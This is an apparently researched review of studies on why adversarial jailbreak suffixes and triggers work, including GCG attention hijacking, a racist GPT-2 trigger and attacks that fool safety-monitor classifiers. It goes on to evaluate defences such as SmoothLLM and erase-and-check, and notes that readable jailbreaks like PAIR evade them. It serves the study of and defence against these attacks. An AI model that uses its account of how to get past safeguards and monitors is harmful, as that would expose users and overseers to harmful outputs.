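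*From Stories to Features* (2026) looks for meaning directly in a model's activations, using a dictionary of "features", patterns of activation that correspond to named concepts. When a suffix found by GCG follows a harmful request, features such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure" shift before the model writes anything. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was in a feature for fulfilling requests written in code. This supports the idea that unreadable strings have an interpretable effect inside the model. But the analysis picks out the largest shifts from many features, and a shift that accompanies an attack may not cause it to succeed.

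### Ordinary reading of a strange text

Rakotonirina and colleagues offer the fourth explanation, which doesn't assume a special region. They argue that models process autoprompts much as they process normal text, and that they process normal text more crudely than people assume. A model may rely heavily on the last token, pick up a few keywords, and make little use of the rest. The search exploits this by keeping the tokens the model uses and filling the other positions with anything that fits.

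The natural control prompts used by Rakotonirina and colleagues support this, since they responded to the same edits in similar ways. After pruning, these prompts also contained both key tokens and fillers, and the last token dominated even more clearly than in autoprompts. In both kinds of prompt, the tokens that pruning most typically removed included many common function words. The researchers suggest that the models use a simplified version of language in which many words have no specific role in a sentence's structure or meaning.

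Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, offer a related account, in which models filter out the noise in a garbled text, keep the keywords and work out how they fit together. They started with short texts, shuffled the words, inserted exclamation marks, and then searched for replacement tokens from which two models could reconstruct the original. They tested the results by asking ordinary questions about the garbled texts, some about invented facts and some requiring simple arithmetic:

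| Models | Questions | Original text | Shuffled text with noise | Garbled text after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two used in the search | Invented facts | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Two used in the search | Arithmetic | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Five others, including GPT-4o | Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Five others, including GPT-4o | Arithmetic | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The column for shuffled text is in effect a shuffling test. Models could still answer about half of the factual questions after the shuffle, probably because many answers are a single name that they can copy. Arithmetic scores fell more, since arithmetic depends on which number belongs to what. The search then doubled the arithmetic score of models that weren't used in it. The garbled texts therefore contain usable information that the shuffled ones lack, and this information isn't specific to the models used in the search.

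To find out which tokens mattered, Duan and colleagues deleted each token in turn and measured how far the model's final internal representation moved. Tokens that also occur in the original text usually caused a larger shift than the others. This fits the idea that the strings are a mix of keywords and noise, but the search started from the original words, and they acknowledge that the finished strings inevitably contain some of them. The search for a jailbreak suffix doesn't start from a scrambled version of its target, so the result may not apply there.

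Their evidence that models restore the word order is harder to interpret. As a model processed more of the question, its representations of the garbled and original inputs became more alike. But both inputs end in the same question, which should make the representations more alike anyway. Comparing the original input with a garbled version of an unrelated text, followed by the same question, would show how much of the increase in similarity depends on the content.

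A training experiment suggests that models don't read these strings entirely as ordinary language. Duan and colleagues trained four models on arithmetic problems in either their original or garbled form, then tested them on new garbled problems. Training on garbled problems led to 31.8% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for training on the originals. The garbled problems must share some regularities that models don't learn from normal text.

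*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) provides the most direct evidence against the ordinary-processing explanation. All three researchers also co-wrote, with one other person, the study that proposed that explanation. They tested two OPT models on questions such as which continent a place belongs to, using human-written prompts, five-token autoprompts and prompts made of number lists that match no real token. The researchers recorded which units became active in the feed-forward layers (these process each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens). On a scale from 0 to 100, activation overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and only 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds.

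Two prompts can lead to the same answer through largely different units. Human-written prompts that activated similar units tended to give the same answers, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.66. The correlation was only 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger one when comparing human-written prompts with autoprompts.

Kervadec and colleagues also found that the units typical of autoprompts responded to code, symbols and word fragments, while those typical of human prompts responded mostly to normal words. They identified only four autoprompt units in each model in their main analysis, although looser criteria gave similar results. Autoprompts themselves contain many symbols and fragments, so some of this difference probably reflects the input more than a separate way of processing it.

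The two studies are compatible if a model follows similar general rules for both kinds of text but uses different parts of the network. The studies also tested different models. The overlap between kinds of prompt tended to be higher in the larger OPT model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The main model in the later study has 6.9 billion, so the gap might be smaller there, but nobody seems to have measured it. Kervadec and colleagues say they can describe how the processing differs but not why. They did establish that it depends on training. When they ran the same search on untrained copies of the larger model, the autoprompts almost never produced a correct answer.

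### Capture of the information flow

A trigger might also work by reducing the influence of the rest of the input. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, using GCG suffixes mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google. Chat software inserts a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's message, which ends with the suffix, and the model's reply.

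The first experiment used 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Nearly every attack failed when attention to the formatting tokens was blocked, but attacks failed only occasionally when attention to other parts was blocked.

Some of this follows from how such models work. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the last formatting token, and the request comes before the suffix, so the request can't pass on any information about the suffix. Cutting the path from the suffix to the formatting tokens therefore hides the suffix from the model until the reply has begun. To address this, Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the experiment with the reply already started in a cooperative tone. For most suffixes, blocking the path still stopped over 60% of the attacks. This lower figure is more informative because it shows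 that the suffix does more than produce a cooperative first word.

The second experiment tested whether the effect at the formatting tokens is enough to make an attack succeed. For 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request, the researchers took what attention had added at those tokens in the successful run and copied it into the failed run. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though the text still contained the unsuccessful suffix.

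They also measured how much of this information came from each part of the prompt. Let *yᵢ* be the vector that token *i* contributes to the last formatting token through attention in one layer, and *Y* the sum of all these vectors. The share of a group of tokens *T* is

$$D_T=\frac{\big\langle \sum_{i\in T} y_i,\;Y\big\rangle}{\|Y\|^2}$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how far the group's contribution points in the same direction as the total. If the total is (4, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the suffix's share is 12/16, or 75%. The shares of all tokens add up to 1.

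In the upper half of the network, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the share of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. In successful attacks, the request contributed very little, which would explain how a model can fail to refuse a request in plain view. Handwritten jailbreaks can work without such a large share, which suggests that capture is a feature of this type of attack.

Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have a larger share. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62) in the layer where it was strongest, so the share accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranking (0.55 squared). The pattern persisted among attacks that the model had refused, so a suffix can have a large share and still fail.

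*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a possible reason for the large share. Certain tokens, such as punctuation marks and chat formatting, receive an unusually large amount of attention from later tokens, and suffix tokens often do too. Weakening the influence of these tokens reduced attack success by up to 84%. If this also applies to other triggers, some punctuation marks could matter for reasons unrelated to meaning. That would fit Cherepanova and Zou's finding that removing all punctuation broke nearly every prompt, although their test lacked a control.

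Attention is only part of the mechanism. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes through attention, but did not determine what that contribution contains or what role the feed-forward layers play. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, also from 2026, examines those layers in four BERT-type classifiers that flag unsafe text. The attack's signal first forms in the early feed-forward layers at the suffix's positions, and attention then carries it to the rest of the text. Suffixes found in separate searches repeatedly activated the same small set of units.

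These units responded to recognizable things, and readable text chosen to activate them also misled safety monitors at least ten times larger. This connects capture to the first two explanations. A classifier may have learned an unreliable cue from its training data, stored it in a few units, and passed the result along through attention. Capture would then be how the trigger exploits that artefact.

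### Reading the GPT-2 trigger's results together

Deleting words from the left of the GPT-2 trigger weakened it, and reordering its words usually disabled it unless the word for a racial group came last. The names of other groups could replace that word, but most random words could not.

These results fit an explanation in which the first three words set a hostile tone and a plural noun at the end names a group for the hostile output to target. The tone could come from the style of those three words, which include capitals and run-together text like those in angry online comments.

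But nobody has shown that the first words are hostile, or even that those particular words are necessary. The missing control is the group noun after random tokens:

| First words | Group noun at the end | Unrelated word at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63% | About 5% |
| Random tokens | No data | No data |
| None | 2% | No data |

(The 63% and 2% come from Wallace and colleagues and count explicitly racist texts from GPT-2. The 5% is the share of random words that led to problematic output for Subhash and colleagues, probably on a different model.)

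If five random tokens followed by the noun produced racist text about 2% of the time, the original first words would have to contribute something specific. If the rate were near 60%, any random string would work, perhaps because GPT-2 associates badly formed text about ethnic groups with low-quality web pages. A rate of 30% would suggest that both play a part. The experiment would take little compute. A researcher could generate one text after each of 100 different random strings, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual string, and repeat the other conditions in the table on the same model.

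Even a complete table would be consistent with several explanations. The trigger could work because its words jointly resemble racist posts (the region account), because the model processes a key word at the end of the prompt in the ordinary way, or because abuse often followed such words in GPT-2's training data. The trigger also works on a larger GPT-2 model, which wrote explicitly racist text 58% of the time, and on OPT-350M. These results make a quirk of one network a less likely cause, but they are compatible with all three explanations. Subhash and colleagues note that triggers tend to transfer between models that use the same tokenizer, so a shared way of splitting text may also contribute.

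### Why edits to the input can't settle the question

A test result favours one explanation over another only if the two give it different probabilities. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For explanations *A* and *B* and a result *r*,

$$\frac{P(A\mid r)}{P(B\mid r)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(r\mid A)}{P(r\mid B)}$$

Suppose *r* is the finding that a trigger stops working without its last token. Ordinary processing predicts this because the last token comes right before the output, and capture predicts it if that token carries most of the trigger's influence. If *r* has a probability of 90% under each explanation, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the odds between the explanations don't change. Repeating the test on a thousand triggers would make the finding more certain but wouldn't favor either explanation.

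Edits are more useful when the explanations predict different results. The success of "tv" as a trigger is easy to explain through artefacts and almost impossible to explain through meaning. Most reorderings of the GPT-2 trigger failed, which counts against the simplest version of the region account, in which word meanings just add up. A supporter could reply that order also affects which region a text falls in, but that version would fit nearly any shuffling result, so it needs support from another kind of evidence.

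Edits also can't show how a model computes its answer. They show only which inputs lead to which outputs, and two networks can agree on every input while computing the answer in different ways. Kervadec and colleagues found that autoprompts and human prompts often led to the same answer through different units, which suggests that this happens within a single network too. The natural controls of Rakotonirina and colleagues show that edits affect the two kinds of prompt similarly, but that alone doesn't show that the model processes them in the same way.

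Different triggers may also need different explanations. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* analysed 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activations predicted very accurately which attempts would succeed, but did poorly on attack methods absent from their training data. If all jailbreaks worked the same way, the classifiers should have been more accurate on new methods. Evidence that a GCG suffix captures attention may therefore reveal little about a three-word trigger for a film-review classifier.

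### What interventions inside the model add

Interventions inside the model can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions about edited text. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, saves the internal activations from one run, and copies some of them into the other. If the output changes, the copied activations had a causal effect. The text stays the same, so its tokens and their positions don't change. Activation patching therefore gives stronger evidence than a map of similar texts or a list of active features, which can only show that something accompanies the attack.

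These experiments have problems similar to those of deletion tests. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, points out that setting a unit to zero can put the network into a state it never normally enters. The output may then change for reasons unrelated to the unit's usual role, much as an unfamiliar placeholder can break a prompt. The study therefore replaces each unit's activation with its average over a set of safe questions. It also compares the effect with that of 300 control units, because changing almost any unit has some effect.

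If one unit takes over when another is disabled, both will look unimportant when tested one at a time, as redundant trigger tokens do. The same study deals with this by repeating the search after disabling the units it has found, which can expose the backups. All of these methods need full access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't use them on most commercial systems.

Interventions are most useful when researchers combine them with edits to the text. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared complete suffixes with one another, but researchers could take the same measurements on shuffled or shortened versions to see whether an edit that disables a suffix also reduces its share of the information flow. If the share stays high while the attack fails, capture can't be the whole explanation.

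For the GPT-2 trigger, a researcher could save the activations at its last word, a noun, and copy them into a run where the same noun follows random tokens. If the model then writes racist text about as often as it does after the original trigger, the first words work mainly by changing how the model represents the noun. If the rate stays low, the model probably needs to use the first words directly as it writes. The results of all edits tried on this trigger so far are compatible with both outcomes.

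## What a fragile trigger implies for defence

If small edits break a trigger but leave a harmless request intact, a defender can edit every input, run the model on the edited versions and compare the results, without needing to recognize the trigger. Researchers proposed several defences of this kind in 2023, soon after the first GCG jailbreaks.

### Random edits and a majority vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) began with a perturbation test on GCG suffixes. The unedited suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters reduced the success rate to below 1% for at least some types of edit.

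Their defence adapts randomised smoothing, which makes a model's decision more stable by combining its answers to many noisy copies of the same input. It works as follows:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt, usually 20 or fewer.
2. Randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy. The changes can fall anywhere, because the defender doesn't know whether the prompt contains a trigger or where it is.
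3. Run the model on every copy, and have a judge decide whether each response is harmful.
4. Take a vote. Harmful responses win only if they make up more than half of the total, so a tie counts as a successful defence.
5. Return a randomly chosen response from the winning side.

If the harmful responses win, the user receives one of them. A defender who trusts the judge could simply refuse at that point.

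Suppose each edited copy defeats the trigger with probability *q*, independently of the others. For an odd number of copies, the chance that most of them defeat it is

$$P=\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}q^t(1-q)^{N-t}$$

With five copies and a *q* of 80%, the defence works if three, four or five copies defeat the trigger:

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2+5(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5=0.205+0.410+0.328\approx 0.942$$

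| Chance that one copy defeats the trigger | 5 copies | 11 copies | 21 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.97% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 82.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 17.4% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Voting over several edited copies of an input makes the defence more reliable only if a single edit defeats the trigger more than half of the time. If an edit succeeds less often than that, voting works worse than using one edited copy.

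Independence is a reasonable assumption for a single trigger, because the program draws each copy's edits separately. It fails if a defender averages *q* over many triggers and puts that average into the formula. The formula can then greatly overstate the protection, because the copies of a robust trigger all fail together. For example, if every trigger has a *q* of 80%, 11 copies stop 98.8% of attacks. If edits instead always defeat 80% of the triggers and never defeat the rest, the average *q* is the same, but the defence stops only 80% of attacks however many copies it uses.

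A defender also can't learn much about *q* from a few copies. Even if all five copies of a prompt produce harmless responses, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for *q* starts at 48%. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* that at least six unanimous copies are needed to raise the lower end above one half.

### What the SmoothLLM guarantee assumes

Robey and colleagues derive *q* from an assumption about the trigger. They call a trigger *k*-unstable if it fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change and works otherwise. In one of their examples, the prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the trigger. Changing 10% of the prompt means picking 16 characters, on average about nine of them in the trigger.

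If *k* is 8, a copy defeats the trigger about 78% of the time, and a vote among ten copies works about 99% of the time. If *k* is 12, these figures drop to about 9% and 0.1%. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the defender estimates the trigger's fragility. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the sharp cutoff by allowing the trigger to still work in a small share of heavily edited copies, but the defender still has to assume a limit on that share.

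The paper's results suggest that the suffixes were less fragile than the first test implied. With two copies, an attack succeeds only if both responses are harmful. Yet with 10% of characters changed, the suffixes succeeded 14% to 40% of the time on Vicuna, depending on the type of edit. This is hard to reconcile with a success rate below 1% for a single edited suffix, since two copies can't both produce harmful responses more often than one does. Judging errors may explain part of the gap. Robey and colleagues report that heavily edited prompts often made the model complain about unrelated words and symbols, and that several judges classify such complaints as jailbreaks.

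### Erasing, paraphrasing and retokenizing

Erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, deletes text instead of adding noise. In its simplest version, it removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of *d* tokens. A safety filter checks the original and every shortened version, and the system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

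This procedure is certified to detect harmful requests with an appended trigger of at most *d* tokens at least as often as the filter detects the same requests without triggers, because one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. Unlike the SmoothLLM guarantee, this certificate doesn't assume that the trigger is fragile, but it offers no protection if the filter fails to recognize the request itself as harmful.

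The certificate makes the system more likely to reject harmless prompts from ordinary users, because every additional check is another chance of a false alarm. When *d* is 20, the filter runs 21 checks. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, the system would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the shortened versions resemble one another, but Kumar and colleagues report that accuracy on safe prompts falls as *d* grows.

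The other main limitation they name is running time, which gets much worse if the trigger could be anywhere in the prompt. For a 50-token prompt, the system would need to try deleting every block of up to 20 consecutive tokens, which takes 811 checks instead of 21.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two simpler methods. In the first, another language model paraphrases the prompt before the main model processes it. On Guanaco-7B, an early open chat model, this reduced attack success from 96% to 33%. The model complied 31% of the time without any attack, so paraphrasing removed about 97% of the increase caused by the trigger.

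The second method, retokenization, uses BPE-dropout to randomly split some of the prompt's tokens into smaller pieces without changing the text. Jain and colleagues reasoned that triggers exploit particular combinations of tokens, while models have seen enough misspellings and broken words to cope with odd splits in ordinary text. Later experiments by Zheng, Liu and colleagues and by Ghosh and Jyothi support the claim about ordinary text, but mainly for instruction-trained models working in English.

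*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) combines rewriting with voting. It rewrites the prompt several times, using methods such as paraphrasing and summarizing, which should preserve the meaning of a legitimate request better than random character changes do.

### What the defences cost

All of these defences also edit prompts that contain no trigger. When Robey and colleagues changed 5% of characters and used 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%.

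*SecurityLingua* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, measured the time and computation that SmoothLLM and erase-and-check add. With 10 copies, SmoothLLM added 2 seconds per query when the model processed the copies one after another and 0.5 seconds when it processed them together. Erase-and-check, with 20 versions, added 4.2 seconds and 0.88 seconds respectively, and used about 9,000 extra tokens per query. SmoothLLM also rejected about 4% of queries.

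*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) compares its own method with both defences. Erase-and-check gave the strongest protection against GCG and two attacks that produce readable prompts, but it made the model much less helpful.

These drawbacks matter more now that models refuse most plain harmful requests without an added defence. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested 16 defences on two small recent models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gave each a single score that weighted security, usefulness and efficiency equally. Using no defence ranked third on Qwen and second on Llama, ahead of SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and paraphrasing on both models. SmoothLLM increased Qwen's response time from 72 to 825 seconds.

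That ranking understates the value of a defence against jailbreaks, because it is based on harmful prompts without jailbreak attacks. The undefended Qwen model complied with under 4% of them, which left little for a defence to improve. In a separate test, Mia and colleagues applied nine jailbreak attacks to 50 harmful instructions. The attacks succeeded in about 153 of 450 attempts (34%) without a defence and about 3 (0.67%) with paraphrasing. A developer who expects deliberate attacks might reasonably accept greater drawbacks for that reduction.

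### Readable jailbreaks

A perturbation defence has less to exploit when the attack reads like an ordinary request, because there may be no fragile string to break. One example is PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes and refines readable prompts to mislead another. In the original results, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. *CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PAIR still succeeded 46% of the time on Vicuna-13B and 24% on GPT-4 with SmoothLLM in place.

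Pratap and colleagues tested the defences on 100 readable jailbreak prompts, most of them in public circulation, using six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Four of the models refused every prompt without a defence. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on the other two, along with the average for all six:

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
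| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |

None of these defences noticeably reduced the average. Changing a few characters doesn't change the request in a role-play scenario, and erase-and-check has no appended trigger to remove. Its results were the same whether it could erase 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. These results don't contradict its certificate, which covers only harmful requests with a short trigger attached.

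Pratap and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that defences sometimes make models less safe. SmoothLLM's 14-point increase on Phi-4 is larger than chance would usually produce in a single comparison, but they made 30 comparisons. Erase-and-check appeared to raise DeepSeek's rate from 0% to 11%, although a filter that only rejects prompts can't make a model comply with more of them. Variation between runs or a detail of the implementation probably explains that increase, and may explain some of the others.

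Paraphrasing was almost completely successful in the tests by Mia and colleagues. That looks inconsistent with these results, especially since their nine attacks included PAIR and other readable ones. The attacks may explain part of the difference, because some of the nine hide the request in a cipher or in code, and a paraphrase could easily destroy that format. The rewriting model might also refuse to paraphrase a harmful request or leave out its harmful part. The protection would then come from that model's safety training, not from the fragility of the attack. Checking whether each paraphrase still contains the harmful request would separate these two explanations.

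### A fragile string and a narrow weakness

The tests in the earlier sections measure a string's fragility, or how easily small changes stop it from working. A fragile string isn't evidence that the model's weakness is narrow, because many other strings may exploit the same weakness.

Cherepanova and Zou's prompts usually failed after a single random edit, but their search could produce new ones for hundreds of unrelated targets. It found working prompts for 13% to 81% of its targets, depending on the model and the type of text. On Vicuna-7B, it succeeded for 81% of the harmful strings but only 35% of sentences from company emails. For targets of up to ten tokens, the success rate on that model was 91%. But the search succeeded for fewer than 3% of targets made of random tokens.

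The number of possible strings helps explain how both can be true. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Replacing one token at a time covers at most 640,000 of them, all close to the original, and leaves completely different strings untested. Even if only 3% of those replacements preserved the effect, roughly the share Rakotonirina and colleagues found in their pruned autoprompts, about 19,000 working variants would remain one edit away.

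Because the search doesn't reward strings for surviving edits, it can return fragile ones even if more robust ones exist. An attacker who knows which defence a system uses can optimise against it. Robey and colleagues tried this against SmoothLLM and found that the adapted attacks were no stronger than ordinary ones. That is encouraging, but a better method might still succeed.

They also argue that most of the computation falls on the attacker, because GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce a suffix and SmoothLLM uses at most about 20 to process a prompt. But an attacker can search for a universal trigger once and reuse it, while the defender has to run extra queries for every request from every user. With ten copies, SmoothLLM adds nine queries per request, so its added queries would outnumber those used in the search after about 28,000 requests.

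To find out whether a change to a model has made it less vulnerable, a developer needs to search for new triggers on the changed model. Old triggers may fail simply because they were fitted to the previous version. Cherepanova and Zou ran new searches on a Llama 2 model and on a version that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The triggers they found made the original model reproduce 66% of 60 facts from the books and the retrained model reproduce 36%.
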